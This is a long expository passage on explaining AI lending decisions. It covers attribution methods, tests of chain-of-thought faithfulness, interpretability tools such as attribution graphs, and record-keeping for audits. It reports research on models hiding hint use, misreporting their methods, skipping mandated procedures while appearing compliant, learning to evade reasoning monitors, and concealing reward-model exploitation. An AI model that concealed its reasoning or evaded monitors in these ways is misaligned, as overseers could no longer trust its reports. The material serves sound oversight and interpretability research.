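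Researchers test these claims separately. To test dependence, they remove the named inputs and measure how far the score falls. To test sufficiency, they keep only those inputs and measure how much of the score remains. The two tests can favour different explanations. Suppose the form lists the applicant's missed payments twice by mistake, and the model gives the same score with one copy as with both. Removing one copy leaves her score at 0.14, while replacing her income with values from all applicants lowers it to 0.10, so the dependence test favours income as the reason. When only one copy is known, the expected score is 0.10, compared with 0.08 when only her income is known, so the sufficiency test favours the missed payments.

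Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation should determine how it is tested. They apply this to a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo for selecting the reasons that lenders must give applicants they refuse. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, compares the applicant with an approved profile and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. They show that this is equivalent to choosing the reasons that score highest on one particular test of faithfulness. A bank that used the same test to check its notices would therefore always get a perfect result. Their analysis covers only refusals made by a model and a fixed cutoff, without a loan officer.

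An attribution can thus be faithful to behaviour if it comes with its claim, reference group and method. "Missed payments account for 0.05 of the difference between this score and the average applicant's" is verifiable. The calculation does not support the stronger claim that "the model refused her because of her missed payments". Weller and Barkett describe CALM's weights as showing what a model does, whatever reasons it writes, but they acknowledge that similar weights are only indirect evidence of a similar process.

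For some purposes, the model's behaviour matters most. A judge who wants to know whether the applicant's birthplace affected her score needs to see how the score responds when the birthplace is changed, and whether other inputs, such as her postcode, carry the same information. The steps inside the model may be irrelevant to the judge's question.

An engineer may need more than an explanation based on inputs and outputs. The two ways of working out sums with brackets in Zednik's example always give the same answers, so any method that uses only inputs and outputs will produce the same explanation for both. Such a method also can't distinguish a scoring model that has put the applicant in an internal category close to "foolhardy" from one that has reached the same scores without such a category. Even thorough tests cover only the application forms that someone has tried, and a model may respond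 quite differently to an unusual applicant whom nobody thought to include.

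## Reasons written by the model itself

The scoring model returns only a number, but the loan agent writes text, and some of it reads like an explanation. Before filling in the form, the agent might write, "The guideline excludes irregular income. Overtime is irregular, so I will enter the basic pay." If the bank stores these sentences in the decision record, the record will seem to contain the agent's reason for leaving out the overtime.

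A rationale consists of the reasons that a language model writes for its own output. The agent can write one afterwards, when the loan officer asks why it entered €2,400 instead of €2,900, or beforehand, as part of its chain of thought. A rationale that comes afterwards cannot have caused the entry. A chain of thought could have, and the case for treating it as the agent's reasons has three steps:

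1. The model produced the text.
2. The text came before the action.
3. So the text caused the action, and anyone who reads it learns why the agent acted.

Unless the harness has falsified the bank's records, they show whether the model produced the text and whether the text came before the entry, but not whether the text caused the entry.

### Two routes from the documents to the form

A language model computes each token from all the text before it. When the agent writes the income figure, that text includes the payslips, the guideline and the instructions as well as its chain of thought. The payslips can therefore affect the figure directly.

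Suppose the payslip prints the basic pay in bold at the top, and the agent tends to copy the first bold figure it finds. The figure would then come from the payslip's layout, and the sentence about irregular income would probably come from the guideline's mention of it. The agent would have entered €2,400 even if the guideline had included overtime.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the same two routes, one from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer and one straight from the prompt to the answer. They set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought, where P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer:

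- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the chain of thought. If €2,400 and €2,900 still seem equally likely, it is 1 bit. If the reader is 99% sure of one of them, it is about 0.08 bits.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Someone who has read the chain of thought could not predict the answer any better by reading the prompt as well.
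- **Necessity:** changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

The agent's sentences about irregular income are sufficient, because a reader can predict the €2,400 entry from them. They are not necessary if the agent copied the figure in bold. They are also incomplete if bolding a different figure would change the entry but not the sentences. Establishing necessity requires an experiment, so a stored transcript is not enough.

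According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a faithful chain of thought has to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined. It need not describe every calculation in the model.

### Planting a hint

The most common experiment tests completeness. Researchers put something in the prompt that is likely to change the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows four steps:

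1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and store its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges it in 50 of them, the rate is 25%. Unchanged answers don't count, because an explanation can reasonably leave out a hint that made no difference.

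Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Both models are now obsolete and predate the training that teaches models to reason at length before they answer.

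In 2025 Anthropic tested two models with such training in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young notes that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an auditor should not assume that a longer explanation is a more honest one.

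Young's own study, from March 2026, covers 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. He used 498 questions and six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not do clearly better. It also depended on the type of hint:

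| Hint in Young's test | Something similar in a loan file | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | The agent's form from the customer's last application | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | A note from a senior underwriter | 53.9% |
| Data tags contain this answer | A field filled in by other software | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | A message that the form accepts only this figure | 77.7% |
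| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | A figure taken from another bank without permission | 79.4% |

The table leaves out the sixth type, which reordered the options and changed only 186 answers. The two hints with the lowest rates resemble material common in a bank's files. If the agent copied €2,400 from last year's form, its chain of thought might well discuss the guideline without mentioning the old form.

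These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. For DeepSeek-R1 alone, Anthropic found 39%, another 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite found 59%, and Young found 74.8%. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to his more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

Young also scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. The overall rate was 69.7% with the first method and 82.6% with the second. For the professor hint, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3% because a passing mention of the professor was enough. Young writes that the ranking of the models stays stable, but Qwen3.5-27B comes first with one method and seventh with the other. A bank should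 therefore test a model on its own documents instead of choosing one by its published score.

Young ran each question only once without a hint. Hosted models can change their answers even at a temperature of 0, so a few of the switches may have happened by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the chain of thought to report. The test is also one-sided, as Barez and colleagues point out, because a low rate shows that the text leaves out important factors but a high rate does not show that the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

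*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches for factors, none of them deliberately planted, that affect a language model's decisions but are mostly absent from its reasoning. In one of its three tasks, the model acts as a loan officer and approves or rejects 2,500 synthetic applications. The method uses McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no decisions.

Suppose the bank changes one detail in 1,000 applications, and 60 approvals become refusals while 20 refusals become approvals. If the detail had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The method also requires stronger evidence when it tests more factors, because testing hundreds of them will produce some false positives. The bank could run this kind of search using only its agent's inputs, decisions and reasoning text.

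### Editing the chain of thought

To test necessity, researchers change the chain of thought and let the model continue from there. The bank could change "The guideline excludes irregular income" to "The guideline includes irregular income" and delete the sentence that follows. If the agent still enters €2,400, the statement about the guideline probably made little difference. The bank could also cut the text off halfway, insert a mistake or rephrase a step.

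Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models in 2023 and found that the effect of a model's written reasoning on its answer varied widely between tasks. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model explains why the square root of 144 is 12, and deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer unchanged.

An auditor can sometimes see the problem without an experiment. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps would have given a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside them. The loan agent might likewise write that the overtime averages €300 and then enter a total that includes €500.

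The result of editing a model's written reasoning is hard to interpret whether or not the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the deleted step may still have played a part in the original run, because models often have several ways to reach a result and one can take over when another fails. If the answer changes, the model may be reacting to text unlike anything it would have written. Separating this effect from a real dependence on the step is an open problem, according to Barez and colleagues.

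A chain of thought can also improve a model's answers for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In some experiments, models solved more problems when researchers added filler, such as rows of dots, which gave the models more tokens over which to compute. Deleting an agent's chain of thought might therefore make its answers worse even if the meaning of the text played no part in producing them.

The bank can run these tests on an open model hosted on its own servers. With a rented model, it can run them only if the provider lets customers submit an edited chain of thought.

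### What a log can check

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models wrote about their work with logs of their tool calls. In the main test, the models had to check 50 files one at a time, but they also had a tool that could process many files in one call. In the default condition, none of the six models read the files individually in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure but used the batch tool in all ten of its sessions.

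The zero is less striking than it looks because the default prompt, which Shin gives as "check these files", does not clearly forbid reading them in a batch. When the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models read between 90% and 100% of the files individually, but GPT-4o stayed at 0% and Llama 3.3 70B reached only 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and nobody appears to have repeated this single-author study.

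In a separate test, removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%. For a bank, the choice of tools may therefore affect compliance more than a promise in the text. Models complied only 4% of the time when told to find and mask personal data before analysing it, even though they had no batch tool, compared with 97% when told to record a rationale for each decision. An agent that reliably records its reasons may thus be much less reliable at following the procedure they describe.

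Nine people who saw only the models' text tried to pick out the sessions in which a model had followed the procedure. The majority identified none of the 15 correctly. Shin argues from a theorem in information theory that no reader, human or machine, can reliably detect the gap from text alone. This is certainly true of two sessions with the same text and different tool calls, but the theorem does not rule out clues in the text. Language models that judged the same sessions were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three categories.

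A log can therefore check what an agent writes about its steps, but not what it writes about how it weighed them:

| Sentence in the agent's rationale | How the bank can check it |
|---|---|
| "I read all three payslips." | Look for three document requests in the tool-call log |
| "The guideline excludes overtime." | Read the version of the guideline that the agent retrieved |
| "The basic pay is €2,400." | Read the payslip |
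| "I left out the overtime because of the guideline." | No log shows this; rerun the agent many times without the guideline |
| "Her birthplace played no role." | No log shows this; rerun the agent many times with another birthplace |

Even the agent's reading of the payslips can only be partly checked. The log shows that the documents were in the model's input, but not that they affected the figure. The reruns in the last two rows, like any replay, show only how the agent tends to behave.

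### When the written steps do some of the work

Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned the technique, and had GPT-4o sort them by how much they relied on it as an explanation. In 21.7%, the method or a safety argument depended on the text being an accurate account of the model's computation. Another 15.2% presented the text as an explanation but did not build on it.

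The share was 14 of 35 in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance, though three papers are weak evidence about a field. The count is an estimate because GPT-4o received only excerpts, which the software selected partly by searching for words such as "interpretability".

Barez and colleagues accept the use of chains of thought, but want anyone who offers one as an explanation to test it and report the results. The best counterargument they present is that on hard tasks, a model that can't solve the problem in one go has to write intermediate results and use them later, which makes the text part of the computation.

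If the guideline counts the average overtime of the last 12 months, leaving out the highest and lowest, the agent would probably have to write down the 12 amounts, remove two and add up the rest. A mistake in the written sum would usually lead to a mistake on the form. Copying the basic pay from a payslip needs no written steps, so whatever the agent writes about it may play no part in producing the answer. It would be sensible to trust the written calculation more than the explanation of the copying, even when the same agent wrote both.

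Incomplete text can also be useful for monitoring, in which a person or another program searches the text for signs of trouble. In a study by Baker and colleagues, chains of thought revealed that models were cheating on programming tasks. METR's investigators relied on similar text to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor doesn't need a full account of the model's reasons if the text mentions the cheating often enough.

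Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail if developers also use the monitor to train the model. When Baker and colleagues made the monitor's output part of the reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking text and kept cheating. A bank that fine-tunes its agent should therefore avoid rewarding it for rationales that auditors like.

Other kinds of training may make the text more faithful. Jia and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Normal training can strengthen the direct route from the guess to the answer. One of their methods stops training from reinforcing that route without changing the model's calculations. They report that shortcuts became more visible in the chain of thought and that, in some settings, wrong guesses misled the models less often.

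If the agent disclosed its shortcut by writing "I copied the first figure in bold", the income would be just as wrong, but the loan officer would have a chance to notice. The models tested had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the methods work as well on the much larger models that a bank would probably rent. Measuring the improvement is also difficult. One of the measures that Jia and colleagues devised for necessity ranked two models in the opposite order from a hint test, so they rely mainly on other measures.

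### Judging the reasons that someone gives

For some purposes, it may not matter whether a rationale caused the decision. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) use a common definition of accountability as a relationship in which someone has to justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum judges the explanation it receives because it can't observe what went on in an official's head. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same standard to AI systems and argue that even a rationale made up after the decision can show which norms the model prioritizes.

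They tested this by fine-tuning three models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, or on reversed versions of those rules. The rules came from a dataset built on Reddit discussions. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was keeping from a partner. Models trained on the reversed rules tended to justify concealment by self-interest, such as avoiding bad consequences, whereas the original models appealed to safety and transparency. Instructions in the system prompt could bring out or suppress these patterns.

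This is good evidence that training and instructions shape the reasons a model writes. An auditor who finds the same odd justification in hundreds of loan files would have reason to check the training data, or a system prompt written by another firm in the chain. The study does not show that the stated reason caused any particular choice.

The comparison with human officials has some merit, since people also invent reasons after the fact, but Barez and colleagues see three differences. First, in an important matter, a forum can cross-examine a person and check the answers against documents, while few people do this with a chain of thought. Second, training can teach a model to keep its aims out of its text, and people don't normally go through anything comparable. Third, inspecting a model's activations raises none of the objections to inspecting a person's brain.

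Justifying a decision is different from explaining how it came about. Suppose the loan officer adopts the agent's sentence and the bank tells the applicant that it excluded her overtime under its guideline. That is now the bank's reason, and she can challenge it. If the current guideline includes overtime, the reason is bad, whatever caused the agent to leave it out. But if she suspects that her birthplace influenced the agent, a well-argued paragraph about overtime doesn't resolve her suspicion, because the agent could have written the same paragraph whether or not it did.

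### What the provider lets the bank store

All of this assumes that the bank receives the chain of thought. Young reports that most open-weight reasoning models return it when customers call them over a network. The provider of a closed model may return all of it, a summary or only the final answer, and the bank should find out which before it designs its decision record.

Young searched chains of thought and final answers for keywords related to the hint. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A bank that stored only this model's answers would have lost every mention of the hint. Keywords are a crude measure, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

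A summary of the model's reasoning may omit the sentence an auditor needs. The bank should label the stored text as a full chain of thought, a summary, or a rationale written after the decision. It should also run its hint tests on the version it receives. If the provider keeps the full text, the contract could require a signed pointer to it.

Full access may also become less useful. According to the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, the model shows "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that Astra's monitorability is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. A 2025 paper co-written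 by OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI adds that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. It has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and it reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument about hard tasks, but those tasks could include the bank's, since copying an income figure from a payslip needs very little reasoning.

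Forkast, a news site, links the change to recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If that is right, the model does more of its computation between tokens, which produces no text for the provider or the bank to store.

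## Explaining what happens inside the model

If the loan agent copies an income figure without writing out any steps, its chain of thought may contain nothing about how it chose that figure. The direct evidence is then in the model's activations. An explanation of model internals describes how specific features affected one another and the output. Features are patterns in the activations that represent something a person can recognise. If the explanation is correct, changing those features should change the output.

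For the missing overtime, such an explanation might be that a feature for bold type strengthened a feature for "the figure to copy", which made the model more likely to enter €2,400. Someone with access to the model could test this by suppressing the bold-type feature while the agent fills in the form. If the agent still enters €2,400, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that predicts some property from a model's activations. Suppose the bank's engineers want to know whether the agent's language model distinguishes regular from irregular pay. They run the model on 1,000 payslips, half of which include irregular pay, and save the activations of one layer at the last token. They fit a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for payslips with irregular pay and low for the rest. Then they try the formula on 200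 new payslips. If it classifies 190 correctly, that layer probably contains information about whether the pay is irregular.

However, payslips with overtime also tend to be longer, so the probe may have picked up length instead. Even if it picked up the right property, the model may not have used that property to produce the income figure. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They accept that probes can test a hypothesis, but expect that thinking of the right one will often be the hardest part.

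### Sparse autoencoders

Reading concepts directly from a model's individual units rarely works, because many units respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has units. For example, four units form six pairs, so a model with four units could represent six concepts by activating a different pair for each. Each unit would belong to three pairs and therefore respond to three unrelated concepts.

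A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle this. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations, x, from a longer list of features, a, most of which are zero for any given input:

a = f(W₁x), x̂ = W₂a

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, f sets weak values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training reduces the squared difference between x̂ and x, plus a penalty for having many active features. In the example with four units, a successful autoencoder would find six features, one for each pair. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

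*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a related network called a transcoder. It predicts a layer's output from the activations that enter it, so it can replace that part of the model. The paper's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active at each token.

Naming features is error-prone. When the researchers checked arithmetic features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that they had misread some of the features. From text examples alone, they had concluded that one feature responded to sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody could check a feature for "irregular income" this thoroughly.

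### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features affected each other and the output on one prompt. It covers a single output token. Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers that process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph in five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations, along with the attention patterns, which show how much each token drew on each earlier one.
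2. Replace the processing layers with transcoder features, which gives a substitute model with more readable parts.
3. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the substitute's activations and the original's, so that both give the same output on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one.
5. Remove whatever had little influence on the output, then label and group the remaining features by hand.

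The contribution in step 4 is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. If another feature contributes −0.1, the receiving feature gets a total of 0.5. It becomes active if that total is above its threshold. Step 5 typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

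Because the graph describes the substitute model, researchers have to test it on the original. Lindsey and colleagues did this with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test whether the model had instead memorised a similar sentence, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

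This is good evidence that the model represented the state as an intermediate step. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Both papers examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In simplified form, the graph has two paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

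When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was now that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so this result didn't fit the pattern as neatly. The feature for 6 and 9 also operates outside explicit sums. In one academic citation, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of a journal, and replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed its answer from 1995 to 1998.

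Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. Its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in this longer exchange contained the same features and two paths as before, with no carrying.

If the loan agent had added basic pay and overtime in this way, an auditor would have no reason to object to the bank's records. The log would be complete, the total would be correct, and the stated method would be one that schools teach and that gives 95. But the model would not have used that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a different process.

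Barez and colleagues class this case as a latent shortcut, a kind of unfaithfulness that they say only someone with access to the model's internals can detect. They describe the text in such cases as "lossy, not false". That seems too generous here, because the model left out its estimate of the size and also reported a step for which the researchers found no evidence. The researchers can't entirely rule out that step, since every graph is missing part of the computation.

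### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into how the model worked for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The substitute model is one source of error. Without error nodes, the best substitute for a small 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. That test excluded tokens that were very easy for the original to predict or that it predicted wrongly. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes close this gap on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software in garbled spelling, almost every node on the garbled words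 was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. A badly scanned payslip might cause the same problem.

The substitute may also get the right answer by a different mechanism. When the researchers made the same changes to the activations of the substitute and the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers.

For the loan agent, a bigger obstacle is probably that the graph takes the attention patterns as given and does not explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Choosing between two figures on a payslip is a similar task. The graph might show only that the agent wrote 2,400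 because the payslip contained 2,400, which the bank already knows.

A graph also leaves out inactive features by default, although their inactivity can be the reason for an output. For example, if something in the guideline suppressed a feature for "include the overtime", that feature would not appear in the graph.

The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method succeeds, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer. Anthropic estimated that even prompts of tens of words take a few hours of effort. A loan file has thousands of words, and the agent produces many tokens about it.

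Smaller models are easier to understand. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model to add six-digit integers and worked out the algorithms it had learned. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that further, and the larger model reused them for both addition and subtraction. The bank's scoring model, which does one job on one short form, may be closer to the addition model than to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

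In the example from Lindsey and colleagues that most resembles a professional decision, the model reads about a patient and suggests a follow-up question. They describe it as a proof of concept, with textbook symptoms and an obvious candidate diagnosis. It shows little about how well the method would work on a real file full of irrelevant and contradictory details.

### Reading words from the middle layers

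A newer method needs no transcoder. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for activations that would make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, relies on the average effect of a small change:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

Here h is the list of activations at one token in a middle layer, and h_final is the corresponding list in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying h by J estimates the effect of h on the last layer, and the model's usual final step converts this estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and position in the text.

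On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens's list included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

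This success rate is not comparable with the quarter of prompts that the graphs explained. The questions came from a narrow set with known intermediate steps, whereas the earlier figure is the researchers' own judgement about more varied prompts. The lens also explains less, because it gives words without the connections between them. However, it works in much newer models, and *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

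The patterns that the lens identifies never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and many tasks bypass them. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often during that task. A probe for the language would presumably have succeeded in both tasks, so the researchers needed the swap to find out which one depended on the word.

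Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, does not involve these patterns. Copying a figure from a payslip could well work without them too, although the experiments did not test it. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it produces mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

Another experiment suggests that the bank would have to examine the agent's activations from the original run, rather than those recorded after asking the agent for its reasons. When the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but character counts appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the line length. If the loan officer asks the agent why it entered €2,400, its activations may likewise contain concepts that were not there when it filled in the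 form.

### What a bank could run and store

A bank that uses a language model through a provider's API receives text but no activations, so it can't use any of these tools. It could ask the provider for an analysis but couldn't check the result.

If the bank uses a popular open-weight model, it can try generating attribution graphs itself with the library presented in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The graphs require a transcoder that matches the bank's model, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that training one can be expensive. Fine-tuning the model may add to the cost by requiring a new transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues trained a new one, with 10 million features, to study a model that other researchers had modified.

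Saving the activations of every decision takes a lot of space. Suppose the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that it passes 8,192 values from one layer to the next at each token. At two bytes a value, one vector per layer comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB per token. A loan file of 10,000 tokens would need 13 GB, compared with about 26 kilobytes for a log of 50 events, and 100,000 applications a year would need about 1,300 terabytes. One vector per layer is enough in principle, because engineers can recompute the rest of each layer from it.

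Keeping the exact weights and the full text, and recomputing the activations when someone needs them, takes much less storage than keeping the activations. A model of this size has roughly 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 GB, as much as the activations for 11 loan files. The bank stores the weights only once for each version of the model, and the text of each application adds a few dozen kilobytes.

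Recomputing the activations is easier than replaying the decision, because the model does not have to generate the agent's text again. The engineers give the model the whole stored text, including what the agent wrote, and save the activations as the model processes it. Random token sampling therefore cannot change the result. Rounding still can, so getting exactly the same values takes the same precautions as an exact replay, though tiny differences should not matter for most analyses.

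The text also has to be complete. If the bank stored a summary of the chain of thought, or omitted a tool result, the model would compute different activations from that point on.

### Does the applicant need any of this?

For the refused loan, explaining the decision by its inputs seems to be enough. The agent left out the applicant's overtime, and including it would have given a score of 0.09, below the limit. She can check the omission against her payslip, and an auditor can check the score by running the scoring model. A graph with hundreds of features would give her nothing to correct or dispute.

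Tests that don't require access to the model's internals can also expose some false rationales. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that someone had worked out the final answer as 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from that answer. The last step was to multiply by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. The researchers also varied the suggested answer, which anyone who can send prompts to the model could do, and the derivation consistently arrived at whatever they had suggested.

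There is a stronger case for examining a model's internals when nobody knows which inputs to vary. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the software that graded its answers and to conceal this, so an auditor who relied on the model's stated reasons would have missed the cause of its behavior. A feature associated with these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of one symptom, an unrequested verse about the model's own poem, from about 48% to 12%.

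Gurnee and colleagues report a similar result for a model trained to write malicious code, where the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But in both cases people had deliberately trained the model to misbehave, so the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important computations in a safety audit. A bank that searched its agent this way and found nothing suspicious could not rule out a problem.

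It could be more practical to look for a hidden proxy in the scoring model. Suppose the form omits the applicant's birthplace, but her postcode, employer and previous bank are each weak evidence of it. Changing these inputs one at a time might barely affect her risk score, even if the model combines them into an approximation of her birthplace. If the model is a neural network, engineers could train a probe to predict birthplace from its activations, remove the pattern that the probe uses, and recompute the score. A fall from 0.14 to 0.09 would suggest that the proxy contributed to the refusal, but would not prove it, because the same pattern might also carry information about her income.

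Even then, the engineers' findings are most useful to her if they lead to a test on inputs. If the activations suggest that the agent copies bold figures, the bank can put the overtime in bold on a test payslip and run the agent again. If they suggest that the agent uses a proxy for birthplace, the bank can change the postcode, employer and previous bank together. A judge can follow these tests without knowing what a feature is. And if two computations give the same result for every possible form, as Zednik's two ways of dealing with brackets do for every sum, the model's use of one rather than the other cannot have affected her loan.

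## Designing the system so that the decision can be explained

An architect can avoid some of this work by choosing components that need less explaining. For instance, the bank could use a scoring model that people can read, or use the language model to read documents but not to make decisions. Such designs are less accurate or less flexible, or take more work.

### A scoring model that people can read

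Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for readable models. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. Her argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to a black box would be the same as the black box, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong in places.
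2. On structured data with meaningful features, such as the entries on a loan form, interpretable models are often about as accurate as black boxes.
3. High-stakes decisions should therefore rely on interpretable models.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes an exception for cases where a black box is "absolutely necessary", but adds that it is unclear whether such cases exist.

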